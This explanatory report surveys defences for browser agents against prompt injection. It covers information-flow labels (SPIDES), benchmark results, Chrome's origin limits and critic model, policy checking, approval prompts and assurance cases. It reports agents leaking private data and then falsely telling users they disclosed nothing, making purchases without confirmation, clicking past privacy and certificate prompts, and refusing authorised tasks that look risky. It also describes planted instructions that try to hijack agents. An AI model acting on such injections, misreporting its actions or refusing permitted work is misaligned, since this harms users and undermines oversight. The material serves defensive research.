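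| Filling in a field or choosing an option without submitting, on any site | The context and everything passed along are trusted, or the site may read all of the data involved |
| Running arbitrary code in the page | Never; SPIDES blocks it |

If a condition for one of the middle three rows fails, the harness asks the user.

### One purchase, step by step

Zverev and colleagues illustrate the labels with a shop's page for £79 earbuds. Suppose the shop is on the user's list, and the user tells the agent to buy the earbuds if they cost less than £80.

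1. The agent opens the page. The context is trusted, so the harness allows it.
2. The agent sees the product's name and price, which the shop vouches for. A review that tells it to ignore its instructions and email a stranger appears only as a variable. The saved card is also a variable, because only the user and the shop may read it.
3. The agent compares £79 with £80 and clicks to add the earbuds to the basket.
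4. At the checkout, it reveals the card's last digits to confirm which card the shop will charge. The context is still trusted, but now only the user and the shop may read it.
5. The agent clicks to place the order. Nothing untrusted has influenced it, so the harness allows the click.

SPIDES does not request the user's approval, even though the last click spends money. It checks whether untrusted data influenced an action, not whether the action is expensive or irreversible.

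Suppose the user asks for whichever earbuds reviewers find most comfortable. The isolated model can read the reviews and name a product, but its answer is untrusted and hidden from the planner. The planner has to reveal the answer to click on the right product, and this makes the context untrusted. The user then has to approve adding the earbuds to the basket, placing the order and every other click on a listed site for the rest of the run. If the agent tries to follow a planted review's instruction to type the card number into a form on another site, the harness asks the user first, because the context is untrusted and that site isn't allowed to read the card number.

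The trip agent would reach this stage early. The conference dates are in an email, and the webmail operator can't vouch for what other people write. Once the agent reveals the email, every click on the airline's, hotel's and bank's sites needs approval. The agent could keep the dates hidden and pass them as a variable, but it would still need approval to type them into the airline's form, unless the email's label allows the airline to read them.

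### Results on MicroNet

To test SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed network of 28 simulated websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. They put 16 of the sites on the user's list and labelled every element on them. The benchmark has 56 harmless tasks, 22 of which require moving data between sites, and 56 attacks. Half of the attacks are meant to trigger an unauthorised action and half to leak private data.

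In 50 of the attacks, the attacker plants instructions. If these reach the main model, the test software replaces the model's next actions with the ones the attacker wants, as if the model always obeyed. These results therefore don't depend on how persuasive the attacker is, unlike the attack success rates that Anthropic and OpenAI publish. In the other six attacks, the attacker plants false data for the agent to rely on, and the model responds as it normally would.

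The table gives the range across two OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra) and three Anthropic models (Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5). UCM is an earlier defence that hides content marked as untrusted but lets the isolated model return simple values, such as numbers, to the planner. Some ranges are based on weighted averages of the results Zverev and colleagues published for separate types of task and attack.

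| Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2–91.1% | 57.5–95.7% |
| SOPGuard | 58.2–93.2% | 53.2–73.2% |
| UCM | 42.9–67.5% | 4.6–6.8% |
| SPIDES | 67.1–86.1% | 0% |

UCM failed only against attacks that used false data, which succeeded 43% to 63% of the time, depending on the model. An extended version of UCM that hides all of the isolated model's answers also blocked every attack, but it completed fewer tasks than SPIDES with every model.

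With GPT-5.6 Sol, SPIDES reduced task completion relatively little, from 91.1% without a defence to 86.1%. With Claude Opus 5.5, completion rose from 58.2% to 67.1%, largely because SPIDES avoided some refusals. Anthropic's safety classifiers had blocked some harmless tasks that involved login details or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid that material from the main model. The increase therefore doesn't show that hiding content helps an agent to plan.

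The completion rates also depend on the user's help. SPIDES requested 1.84 approvals on average per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, and in the harmless tasks the simulated user approved every request. To compare the defences fairly, Zverev and colleagues added approval requests to the other defences until all offered the same protection. With up to eight approvals allowed per task, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or UCM on every model. It also roughly doubled the estimated cost of running the models, from $0.17–$0.66 per task to $0.37–$1.42.

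MicroNet's designers wrote both the sites and the labels, so it provides good evidence that the rules work when the labels are right. It can't show how often real operators would make labeling mistakes.

### When tasks need replanning

Only 15 of MicroNet's 56 tasks are data-dependent. AgentDojo is even less demanding, since only six of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026). A defence that holds the agent to its first plan can therefore look secure on AgentDojo and still complete most tasks.

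AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, software repositories and daily life, all of which require replanning. The average task takes about seven steps across three applications. In one scenario, the shop's checkout requires a one-time password, which it sends to the user's inbox. The agent finds this out only when it tries to pay, and then has to follow an instruction that came from the website. Li and colleagues combined the tasks with 28 attack goals to produce 560 attack cases, and tested ten defences.

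The table gives the results with GPT-4o, except for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model.

| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after each tool call | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text with special delimiters | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
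| ProtectAI | Filters tool results | 0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | Filters tool results | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | Filters tool results | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the permitted tools at the start | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the whole program at the start | 0% | 0% | 0% |
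| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the run | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Makes a plan, then checks departures from it | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks with any of the 12 models. Tool Filter often removed tools at the start that the agent later needed. DRIFT did better because it allows some changes of plan, but it still completed almost 50% fewer tasks than the undefended agent. As in Ma and colleagues' tests, ProtectAI and PIGuard blocked helpful content, such as a request to log in.

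The defences still greatly reduce task completion when the agent uses a better model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 71.7% of the tasks without a defence, but 28.3% with DRIFT, 16.7% with Progent and none with Tool Filter or CaMeL.

The attack results are weaker evidence than the completion rates. Li and colleagues mainly used a well-known attack template, which was probably in the training data of newer models. It succeeded against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 0.9% of cases, and attacks adapted to the scenarios succeeded in 3.0%. The researchers also told agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation. CaMeL relies on confirmation when an action has to depend on untrusted data, so it might have scored above zero with a user available.

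This test did not include SPIDES. Its planner can reveal data and then revise its plan, which CaMeL's can't, and it completed at least 92% of MicroNet's data-dependent tasks with every model. But each time the planner reveals untrusted text, the user gets more approval requests. SPIDES would probably complete far more tasks like AgentDyn's than CaMeL would, with the user supervising much of the work.

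Xiang and colleagues would let a model make some of these decisions instead. When the agent wants to change its plan, a second model would judge the proposed change, seeing only a structured description of it and not the web page that prompted it. They accept that this rules out a complete formal guarantee. They aim to make attacks difficult while keeping the agent useful, and they point out that human assistants also fall for phishing emails. This is a reasonable aim for bookings that the user can cancel, but a weak basis for letting an agent make large payments.

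### What "by design" covers

Zverev and colleagues say that SPIDES achieves its 0% attack success rate "by design". The guarantee is that, without the user's approval, untrusted text can't cause a consequential action or send private data to a site that isn't allowed to read it. This follows from the rules and does not depend on how well the model resists attacks. It is a much stronger claim than a low measured attack rate, but it holds only under several assumptions.

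The security guarantees depend on correct labels. If a shop forgets to mark its reviews as untrusted and no surrounding label covers them, SPIDES treats them as trusted, and a planted review can trigger a purchase. Narisetty and colleagues report the same weakness in FIDES, which also treats unlabeled data as trusted. Likewise, if the user leaves their bank off their list, SPIDES treats their balance as public and does not apply its stricter rule to clicks on the bank's site.

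Listed sites have to stay honest and secure. A dishonest operator can label an attack as trusted, and so can an outsider who inserts code into the page, for instance through a compromised software supplier.

The user has to judge approval requests correctly. In the tests, the simulated user approved every harmless request and refused every one that an attacker had influenced. A real user who approves a malicious request removes the protection for that action.

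The guarantees also cover only harms that the labels can express. SPIDES identifies readers by site, so it can't distinguish a colleague from a stranger on the same webmail service. In that case, only the rule about trusted context protects the user. SPIDES also doesn't prevent harm caused by misleading text alone. A hostile review can still distort the summary that the isolated model writes for the user, who may then book a bad hotel. Data can sometimes leak indirectly, too. CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such leaks, one of which used errors that an attacker could trigger.

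Even if all these assumptions hold, the agent can still make mistakes of its own. Costa and colleagues note that models misread users' intentions and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trusted. If the context is trusted, SPIDES allows the agent to send private data to any site, because no attacker could have influenced the decision. The trip agent could therefore book the wrong week or email the user's itinerary to the wrong colleague without breaking a rule. Developers still have to measure such errors by testing, which is difficult when the agent's use is open-ended.

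Independent attacks on these systems are also rare. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, tested Progent with attacks designed to make it grant extra permissions. The standard attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it, while the adapted attack succeeded in 2.6%. This is only mild evidence that such defences withstand attackers who know about them, because the study used a small model and one hand-written attack, and the paper is not peer-reviewed. SPIDES's worst-case test covers attacks on the model more thoroughly, but it doesn't cover attempts to corrupt labels, deceive the user or exploit bugs in the harness.

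### Whether site operators will label their pages

SPIDES relies on website operators to label the elements of their pages, which mainly protects other people's users. Zverev and colleagues compare the labels to accessibility information, which many sites already provide, and argue that most operators would find the extra work manageable. Each label also applies to the elements nested inside the labeled one, so an operator could label a whole review section at once.

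The comparison with accessibility information is fair for the amount of work but less so for the motive. Accessibility information helps people use a site, and many countries require it by law. Labels would help a shop if agents abandoned purchases because of too many approval requests, and they would help a bank if they reduced fraud that it has to refund. A company that runs its own internal applications has the clearest reason to add labels, because it controls the pages and bears the losses. SPIDES could therefore work well inside organisations before it works on the open web.

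Other operators have reasons not to label their pages, or to label them badly. An operator that earns money by influencing agents' recommendations would not want to mark its promotional text as untrusted. Site operators themselves placed most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on public pages. It is also harder to specify who may read data than whether the data is trustworthy. An airline would have to list every calendar and email service that may receive a passenger's itinerary, or its customers would face approval requests for ordinary tasks.

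Partial adoption would weaken the protection SPIDES gives. If a user lists a site before its operator has labelled it, SPIDES treats strangers' text there as trusted, but leaving the site off the list removes protection from any account the user has there. SPIDES could instead treat unlabelled content on listed sites as untrusted, but agents would then have to ask for approval far more often.

A browser maker could label popular sites itself instead of waiting for their operators to do it, perhaps with a model that reads each page and guesses which parts strangers wrote. Zverev and colleagues warn that automatic labelling may introduce errors. An attacker could also write a review that the labelling model mistakes for the shop's own text. The browser maker would then have to measure how often such reviews succeed, as developers already do for prompt injection.

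## Limiting an agent's authority and asking for approval

An agent's owner can limit its authority without waiting for website operators to label anything. The agent plans freely, while the harness enforces limits on what it can read, change, spend or send. Suppose the trip agent can pay only one airline and one hotel, up to $900 in total, and can email only four named colleagues. The owner can then list every payment the agent could make and everyone it could email, even though the task is open-ended and nobody can list every way the agent might search fares and inboxes. An engineer can verify the spending limit by attempting a $901 payment.

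The UK's National Cyber Security Centre favours this approach to prompt injection. One of the centre's technical directors, quoted in The Hacker News, wants more "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards that constrain the actions of the system".

### What a credential permits and what the user authorised

A credential, such as a password, login session or access token, determines what a service will let an agent do, which may be far more than the user wanted. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, gives the example of an agent that processes invoices. The agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The company's rules may permit the vendor and the amount, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would recognise a new commitment and refer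 it to someone else, and conventional software would stop because its rules don't cover renewals, but the agent may infer that renewing is part of the job.

The trip agent faces the same problem with the hotel's loyalty scheme, because the signed-in browser permits an enrolment that the user never requested.

OpenAI suggests assessing an agent by its "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome it can produce before another independent decision is needed. Without limits, the trip agent might empty a bank account. With the limits above, it could waste $900 and send four colleagues something embarrassing. The data an agent can read needs a separate limit. Even if a person approves every reply a customer-service agent drafts, the agent has still read the customers' records and may be able to disclose them by another route.

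Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, explains that in Chrome's enterprise version, an agent can't open or export data that the employee has no right to. This company access rule limits the agent to the employee's authority, which is still usually much more than one task requires.

### Ways to narrow an agent's authority

OpenAI's guide describes how a company can issue credentials for a single task. When an employee requests work, the company's systems create a task token, a digital record tied to that employee, the running agent and the permitted purpose. The harness exchanges the token for short-lived credentials that each work for one resource and one action. The credentials stay out of the model's context, so planted text can't cause the model to reveal them. A credential may still work after the task ends, so revoking the agent's authority is a separate step from stopping the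 agent.

The guide also recommends giving each agent its own identity, so that logs record which agent acted, for whom and on what task. Consumer products often lack this separation. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026) describes ChatGPT Agent as running in a cloud browser, while Claude for Chrome works inside the user's own browser. If an airline can't distinguish the agent from the user, it can't set a lower spending limit for the agent.

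Agent makers and website operators disagree about whether agents should identify themselves. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Amazon threatened legal action because Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, did not identify itself. Perplexity justifies ignoring the instructions that sites publish for crawlers by comparing its assistants to human ones. The index adds that sites have no established way to verify an agent or negotiate terms with it.

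Payment systems are starting to provide ways to limit an agent's authority. PPC Land's *Chrome auto browse lets AI agents book travel and fill forms alone* describes the Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard that Google launched with retailers in January 2026. The protocol divides a purchase among the platform running the agent, the business selling the goods, a credentials provider and a payment processor. The user links their shop account through OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving software limited access without sharing a password, and the parties exchange payment tokens. Chrome supports the protocol, but a scan of more than three million websites in May 2026 found only 26 public implementations. For now, an agent booking a trip would have to buy almost everything through ordinary web pages.

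These mechanisms differ in whose help they need.

| Mechanism | What it does for the trip agent | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted sites and tools | Limits where it can act | Nobody's; the harness enforces it |
| Separate browser profile | Limits which accounts it can reach | Nobody's |
| Spending cap | Limits the total loss from payments | The bank or card issuer; a cap in the harness needs no help but depends on reading the price correctly |
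| Separate identity | Lets services set lower limits for the agent and record its actions | Each service must recognise agents |
| Short-lived credentials for one task | Limit what a misused login can do, and for how long | Each service must issue and enforce them |
| Delayed or reversible action | Gives the user time to cancel | Nobody's for holding an email before it goes out; the service's for reversing an action |

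In an open environment, the user can't make an airline or hotel cooperate, so the first three mechanisms matter most. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends a browser profile that contains only the accounts a task requires, with no personal password manager unlocked. It warns that an incognito window does not isolate accounts if the agent's extension and the login are available there. The trip agent's user could leave the bank account out of the profile and supply a prepaid card with $900 on it.

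Delays suit some actions better than others. Holding the email to colleagues for an hour does little harm, but if the booking is delayed, the fare may no longer be available.

Permissions that are safe separately can be dangerous together. OpenAI's guide points out that an agent with access to sensitive data can leak it if the agent can also send messages outside the company. An update may also give a read-only tool the ability to write, so the guide recommends blocking new functions until someone has reviewed them. This advice is sensible, but the guide doesn't measure how much harm it prevents.

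### How Chrome restricts its agent

Chrome enforces limits in the browser, so websites don't have to change anything. Parker described the design in December 2025, and Google launched auto browse on 28 January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Chrome’s AI Agent Can Now Browse Web on Behalf of Users* (2026).

For each task, a gating function selects the relevant origins and sorts them into read-only and read-writable sets. The agent may read content from both sets, but may click and type only on read-writable origins. If a page contains a frame, such as an advertisement, from an origin outside both sets, Chrome doesn't show that frame to the model. Data from either set can go only to read-writable origins.

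The planning model can propose a new origin, but Chrome checks that it is relevant before opening it. Chrome runs the same check if a page tries to send the agent elsewhere. A hijacked model might hide private data in a web address it makes up, so a fixed rule restricts the addresses it generates to known public ones. The gating functions never see untrusted web content, so an attacker can't give them instructions directly.

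A second model, the User Alignment Critic, then reviews each action the planner proposes. It receives only metadata about the action and checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. If it rejects the action, it gives the planner feedback so the planner can try something else. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

Because the critic doesn't see the page, text planted there has little chance of influencing it, but the critic also lacks information the page contains. If the user asked for a flight, clicking "Buy" on the airline's site appears to serve the goal even when the planner has chosen the wrong week. The planner also writes the proposal, so an attacker who controls the planner might make a harmful action look relevant. Parker claims only that web content can't poison the critic directly.

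Chrome also asks the user to confirm in three situations:

- before the agent opens a site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banks and medical portals
- before it signs in with a password from Google's password manager, which the model can't read
- before a purchase, payment, message or other consequential action.

The first check is deterministic, because Chrome only has to look up the site. The third is harder, because the system has to recognise when a click will buy or send something. Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause" in these cases, and compares this mechanism to Google's other safety classifiers, which the company keeps improving to catch edge cases.

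The first version of Chrome's design was also incomplete, because it restricted where the agent could act but did not yet enforce a separate list of what it could read. In August 2026, Berschadski again described the critic, the origin limits and the stops for approval, but did not say whether Chrome now enforces both limits. He added that Chrome's history marks pages the agent opened in the background, and that companies can apply their rules against data leaks to agents. Google pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaching these boundaries, for instance by making the agent take a rogue action without confirmation. The payments are a useful way to get independent attacks, but they don't measure how often attacks succeed.

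Even with complete origin sets, a hijacked trip agent could email private data to a stranger from the user's webmail. The same-origin policy has the same weakness. The main protection is then asking the user to confirm messages before the agent sends them.

An agent can also leak data through its choices, without sending any text. In *AgentTell* (2026), agents read private information on one website and then did a task on another. The task didn't require the information, and the user had told them not to disclose it. Their choices still revealed it in 61.1% of sessions, with no attacker involved. In one test, agents that had read the user's affiliation chose the matching route 90.3% of the time. An origin check or a critic is unlikely to block such a click, because it is a normal step in the task on a permitted site.

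### Checking each action against a policy

Chrome's critic uses a model to judge whether an action is relevant. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, leave the decision to ordinary code. ActGov reduces each proposed tool call to a short record with a fixed set of possible values, such as whether the task permits this tool, whether an argument came from an untrusted source and whether an earlier step still needs approval. The code compares the record with three kinds of rules:

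- Task permissions limit the agent to the tools and resources the user's request needs.
- Hard invariants apply to every task, for example by banning outgoing network actions that derive from injected content.
- Procedural obligations set extra conditions in uncertain cases, such as when it is unclear whether the agent has the right recipient.

A language model drafts the rules before deployment, using tool specifications, ordinary tasks and records of successful attacks. The Z3 solver then searches all possible records for one where applying the rules would break a stated security requirement. If it finds one, the model revises the rules. An administrator reviews the final set.

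The solver's proof covers the rules but not the accuracy of the records they are applied to. A language model fills in some of the values in those records, including where an argument came from. If it labels an attacker's account number as the user's own, the code will apply the correct rule using that false label.

Zhang and colleagues tested ActGov on AgentDojo and AgentDyn. They also applied the policies built for each benchmark to the other. The table gives the results with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent.

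| | No defence | Policies for the same benchmark | Policies for the other benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDyn: tasks completed without attack | 76.7% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | 8.6% | 0.7% | 0% |
| AgentDojo: tasks completed without attack | 87.8% | 75.5% | 22.4% |
| AgentDojo: attacks that succeeded | 6.1% | 0% | 0% |

On AgentDyn, ActGov completed far more tasks than the older defences, none of which exceeded 30% with any of the four models tested. It also reduced successful attacks, but from a low starting rate. With DeepSeek, about 24 of 280 attacks succeeded without a defence and two with ActGov. The 60% completion rate may be somewhat too high, because the test probably included tasks used to build the policies. All the AgentDyn completion rates correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 60, the benchmark's total.

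The last column matters most for open-ended use. On unfamiliar tasks, ActGov blocked every attack but also most of the legitimate work. This is a safe way to fail, but it means that ActGov's policies also work well only on a limited range of tasks. A retailer could build policies for its refund agent's five tools and expect them to keep working, but the trip agent's developer would need policies for services that nobody had considered when writing the rules.

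### Whether models can judge what is authorised

If no rule covers an action, the model has to work out whether the action is permitted. *AGENTBOUNDARY* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models do this, using 1,000 families of four tasks that share the same tools and workflow. The two most informative tasks in each family are one that looks risky but that the user has authorised, and one that looks routine but leads to an unauthorised action. An agent that relies on appearances will get both wrong.

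| Agent | Completed risky-looking authorised tasks | Safe on routine-looking unauthorised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| GPT-5.5 in the OpenClaw harness | 36.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |

A comparison of the two Qwen models suggests that refusals cause many of the failures on authorised tasks. The uncensored version completed 90.2% of these tasks, but it was much worse at avoiding unauthorised actions.

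Yang and colleagues derived the authorised tasks from harmful ones and deliberately kept them looking suspicious, so 28.7% is not an estimate of how often GPT-5.5 completes ordinary work. A language model simulated the tools, and automatic judges scored the runs. People's scores were within one point of the judges' on 91.0% of helpfulness ratings, but on a four-point scale, a one-point difference can turn a pass into a failure.

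Yang and colleagues then trained a small model to rewrite the agent's reasoning before each action, based on the run so far. Across ten agents, completion of the authorised tasks rose by 18.2 percentage points on average, and safety on the unauthorised ones rose by 5.4. For GPT-5.5, completion doubled to 57.8% with no loss of safety on the routine-looking tasks. Its safety across all four kinds of task, however, fell from 99.4% to 95.5%. They trained the rewriting model on tasks built on the same principle as the test, so it may help less on other kinds of task.

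These results favour explicit permissions over asking the model to be careful. If the harness has a record that the user authorised sending passport details to the airline, nobody has to infer the authorisation from how the request looks. A cautious model may still refuse to send the details, though, because the harness can't force it to act.

### What the user sees when asked to approve

Approval is useful for decisions that no rule can settle in advance, such as whether a cheaper fare is worth an early start. Its value depends on what the user sees, and a prompt such as "Allow the agent to click Continue?" doesn't show what the click will do. OpenAI's guide recommends showing the proposed effect, the resource it will change and the destination, as in "Pay $412 to the airline for a non-refundable ticket on 3 May".

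The agent shouldn't write the description of the action that the user is asked to approve, because a hijacked or mistaken model may misdescribe what it is doing. In 34.5% of the sessions in which *AgentTell*'s agents leaked private information, they told the user afterwards that they had disclosed none. The harness can instead build the description from a structured tool call. But in a browser, it has to take the price and the payee from the page, which an attacker may have altered.

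Approval also fails if the agent never asks for it. Rabanser and colleagues cite a purchase that OpenAI's Operator made without its user's confirmation. A spending cap enforced by the card issuer would still have applied. Some products ask for approval far less than others. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that ChatGPT Agent stopped for approval before sensitive operations, while Comet carried on by itself once started.

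Agents can also answer questions meant for the user. Help Net Security's *Browser agents don’t always respect your privacy choices* reports on a study of eight browser agents released or updated in 2025, including ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Claude for Chrome. The researchers found 30 vulnerabilities, at least one in every product.

| Area | Vulnerabilities | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 8 | One agent used a browser 16 major versions out of date |
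| Unsafe websites | 8 | Six agents gave no warning on a known phishing test page |
| Tracking across sites | 3 | Two agents kept only some of the data that sites store separate |
| Privacy prompts | 5 | Four agents accepted all cookies in at least one test |
| Disclosure of personal data | 6 | One agent tried to submit a credit card number |

One agent accepted cookies because the banner was blocking the page it needed for its task, even though the banner offered an equally accessible way to refuse. Another agent's model clicked through the browser's warning about an untrustworthy certificate. An agent trying to finish a task treats such prompts as obstacles, so approval requests have to appear outside the page, in a part of the browser the agent can't operate.

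The 30 problems show that controls designed for people can stop working when an agent uses the browser. The count does not measure how often users are harmed, and developers may have fixed some of the problems since.

### How many times the trip agent would ask

The number of approval requests depends on when the agent must ask. Under a strict rule, it asks before every click or form submission on a signed-in site, much as SPIDES would after untrusted text enters the agent's context. Under a loose rule similar to Chrome's, it asks only before opening the bank's site, paying or sending a message. The counts below assume the agent completes the task without any wrong steps.

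| Stage | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|
| Search email for the dates, budget and colleagues | 6 | 0 |
| Choose and buy a flight | 10 | 1 |
| Choose and book a hotel room | 10 | 1 |
| Open the bank's site and confirm, for each of two payments | 4 | 4 |
| Add two calendar entries and move a meeting, which notifies the others | 6 | 1 |
| Email the colleagues | 2 | 1 |
| **Total** | **38** | **8** |

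If each request takes 15 seconds to read properly, the user spends nine and a half minutes per trip reading requests under the strict rule and two minutes under the loose one. The strict rule therefore leaves the user little reason to have an agent book the flight.

Nearly all these requests are legitimate. If an attacker hijacks one trip in 1,000 and each hijacked trip produces one malicious request, the user sees about 8,000 legitimate requests for each malicious one under the loose rule, and 38,000 under the strict one. This gives the user little reason to keep reading the requests closely. Simulated users, like the one in the SPIDES tests, can't show how quickly real people start approving out of habit.

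Suppose a share c of harmful actions triggers a request, and the user refuses a share q of those. The share of harmful actions that go ahead is:

1 − c × q

Suppose the loose rule requires approval for 90% of harmful actions and an attentive user refuses 90% of those, so 19% of harmful actions go ahead. If the strict rule requires approval for all of them but a tired user refuses only half, 50% go ahead. The strict rule is safer only if the user refuses more than 81%. These values are invented, but a developer could measure the share of harmful requests that users refuse by planting some among real requests in a trial with volunteers.

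OpenAI's guide warns that too many approval requests can also push people towards less controlled tools. One response is to let a model approve routine actions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, when the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode approves a browser action, the Chrome extension skips its own check of whether the user has allowed that site. This interrupts the user less often but replaces a fixed check with a model's judgment. A rule that denies a site outright still applies, so the handbook recommends one for any site the agent should never use.

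The trip agent could better combine several decisions in one request. It could search first, without permission to spend or send anything, and then present the flight, the hotel, the total price and the draft email together. Once the user approves, the harness permits only those payments and that message, and asks again only if something changes, such as the fare. The user approves once, apart from any confirmation the bank requires, but still has to check the plan for problems, such as a flight that lands after the opening session.

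## Building an assurance case for an open-ended agent

The trip agent's developer can collect test results, attack success rates and proof that certain limits hold, but someone still has to decide whether this evidence justifies releasing the agent. An assurance case is a structured argument that links a top claim to sub-claims, the evidence for each and the known doubts. Engineers write assurance cases, usually called safety cases, for railways, aircraft and offshore oil platforms. A written case lets others check the builder's reasons for thinking the system is acceptable.

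### Claims, evidence and defeaters

One claim in an assurance case might be that the trip agent cannot spend more than $900. The evidence is that the card issuer declined a test payment of $901 on the agent's prepaid card. The argument is that this card is the agent's only means of payment, so the card's limit caps what the agent can spend. The case also assumes that the user won't add money to the card.

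A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. It can attack a case in three places:

- The claim may be false. A card statement shows a $950 charge.
- The evidence may be unsound. Engineers ran the test on the issuer's practice system, which applies different rules from the real one.
- The evidence may be sound but fail to support the claim. The prepaid card has a limit, but the airline's site also has the user's personal credit card on file.

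Saved cards are easy to overlook because every test of the prepaid card passes. Once someone raises the problem, the developer can gather more evidence, for instance by checking the airline account for other cards. The developer can also narrow the claim to "no more than $900 from the prepaid card", or leave the doubt in the case, marked as unresolved, where whoever approves the agent will see it.

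The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand, recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which helps to find defeaters. Analysts ask what would happen if each instruction that controls a system were given wrongly, omitted, given at the wrong time or stopped too soon. Asking this about the user's approval of a fare reveals that the fare might rise before the agent pays, or that the agent might use yesterday's approval for a different flight. In either case, the user would pay for something they hadn't approved, even if the approval screen, the card and the airline's site all worked as intended.

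### One-sided cases and independent challenge

The standard objection to assurance cases is that they invite one-sided argument. Developers write the case and want to release the agent, so they may look for supporting evidence and stop once they have enough. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 public review of the accident found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the case as paperwork.

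Defenders of assurance cases reply that someone independent should challenge each one. The challenger needs to see failed tests as well as successful ones, run new attacks and have the authority to reject the case. Being independent in name is not enough, since Haddon-Cave also criticised the firm that served as independent adviser on the Nimrod case. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend regular third-party reviews of systems that give agents high privileges, but those reviewers would need the same access and authority.

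The objection applies equally to a developer that publishes only a benchmark score. Such a developer doesn't explain why an agent that passed 92% of tests is fit to use a person's credit card. A written case at least states that reasoning, so critics can challenge it.

### Four claims for the trip agent

No evidence could settle the claim "the agent is safe", because it specifies neither the harm nor the conditions. The developer first needs to define an operating envelope, the conditions under which the claim is meant to hold. In this example, the agent arranges return trips for one adult to one city, using one airline and one hotel site. It buys only refundable fares and rooms, pays with a prepaid card that holds $900, and can email four named colleagues. Its browser profile contains only the user's webmail, calendar, airline and hotel accounts, with no access to the bank. The envelope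 also specifies the model and harness versions.

Four narrower claims can then replace the broad one. The test results are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Strength | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot spend more than $900. | The card's limit, attempts to exceed it and a search for other means of payment | Strong, because it doesn't depend on the model | A second saved card, or a booking that creates a debt |
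| Untrusted text cannot trigger a payment unless the user approves the payee and amount. | A rule enforced outside the model, tested with an attacker choosing every action | Strong for the rule, weaker for the user's attention | A misread price, a software fault or approval out of habit |
| The agent books the right trip at least 89% of the time. | 368 successes in 400 sampled trips | Moderate, and only for current versions | A redesigned site, an unrepresentative sample or a faulty success check |
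| The user notices other booking errors in time to reverse them. | A trial with planted errors, plus the refund terms | Moderate for bookings, weak for emails, absent for leaked data | An error the user can't see, or a missed cancellation deadline |

One attempted payment of $901 is too narrow a test of the $900 spending cap. Engineers should also try two payments of $500, a purchase in another currency and a hotel deposit. They should check whether the agent could use the inbox to reset a password and reach another account with a saved card. Guests often pay for refundable rooms on arrival, so requiring refundable bookings, which makes mistakes reversible, can also create a debt that the card's limit doesn't cover. The developer could require prepayment, or count the hotel's no-show fee towards the cap.

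Information-flow control could support the payment claim if the airline labelled its pages, but this case assumes the airline hasn't. The developer therefore treats everything on the pages as untrusted and requires approval for every payment. Engineers can test the approval rule much as SPIDES was tested, by replacing the model with a script that attempts whatever payments an attacker would want. The rule is weaker if the harness reads the price and payee from the airline's page. A card locked by the issuer to one merchant and amount would avoid this problem.

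In its guide, OpenAI recommends placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, which favours putting payment controls on the card rather than in the harness. It also separates enforced controls from advisory ones, such as a model that reviews actions and recommends escalation, and warns against relying on advisory controls alone to prevent effects that must never happen automatically. A reviewing model may therefore reduce the number of bad payments the agent proposes, but it can't support a claim that unapproved payments are impossible.

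To estimate the completion rate, the developer runs 400 requests on copies of the two sites. The requests come from a period when the agent could only search and propose trips. The agent completes 368 of them, or 92%, with a 95% interval of about 89% to 94%. This result supports the claim only for sites that behave like the copies and for requests in the stated class.

The system also needs a filter to keep out unsuitable requests. Wrongly admitting a few would barely change the success rate, but it could have a much larger effect on the rate of severe failures.

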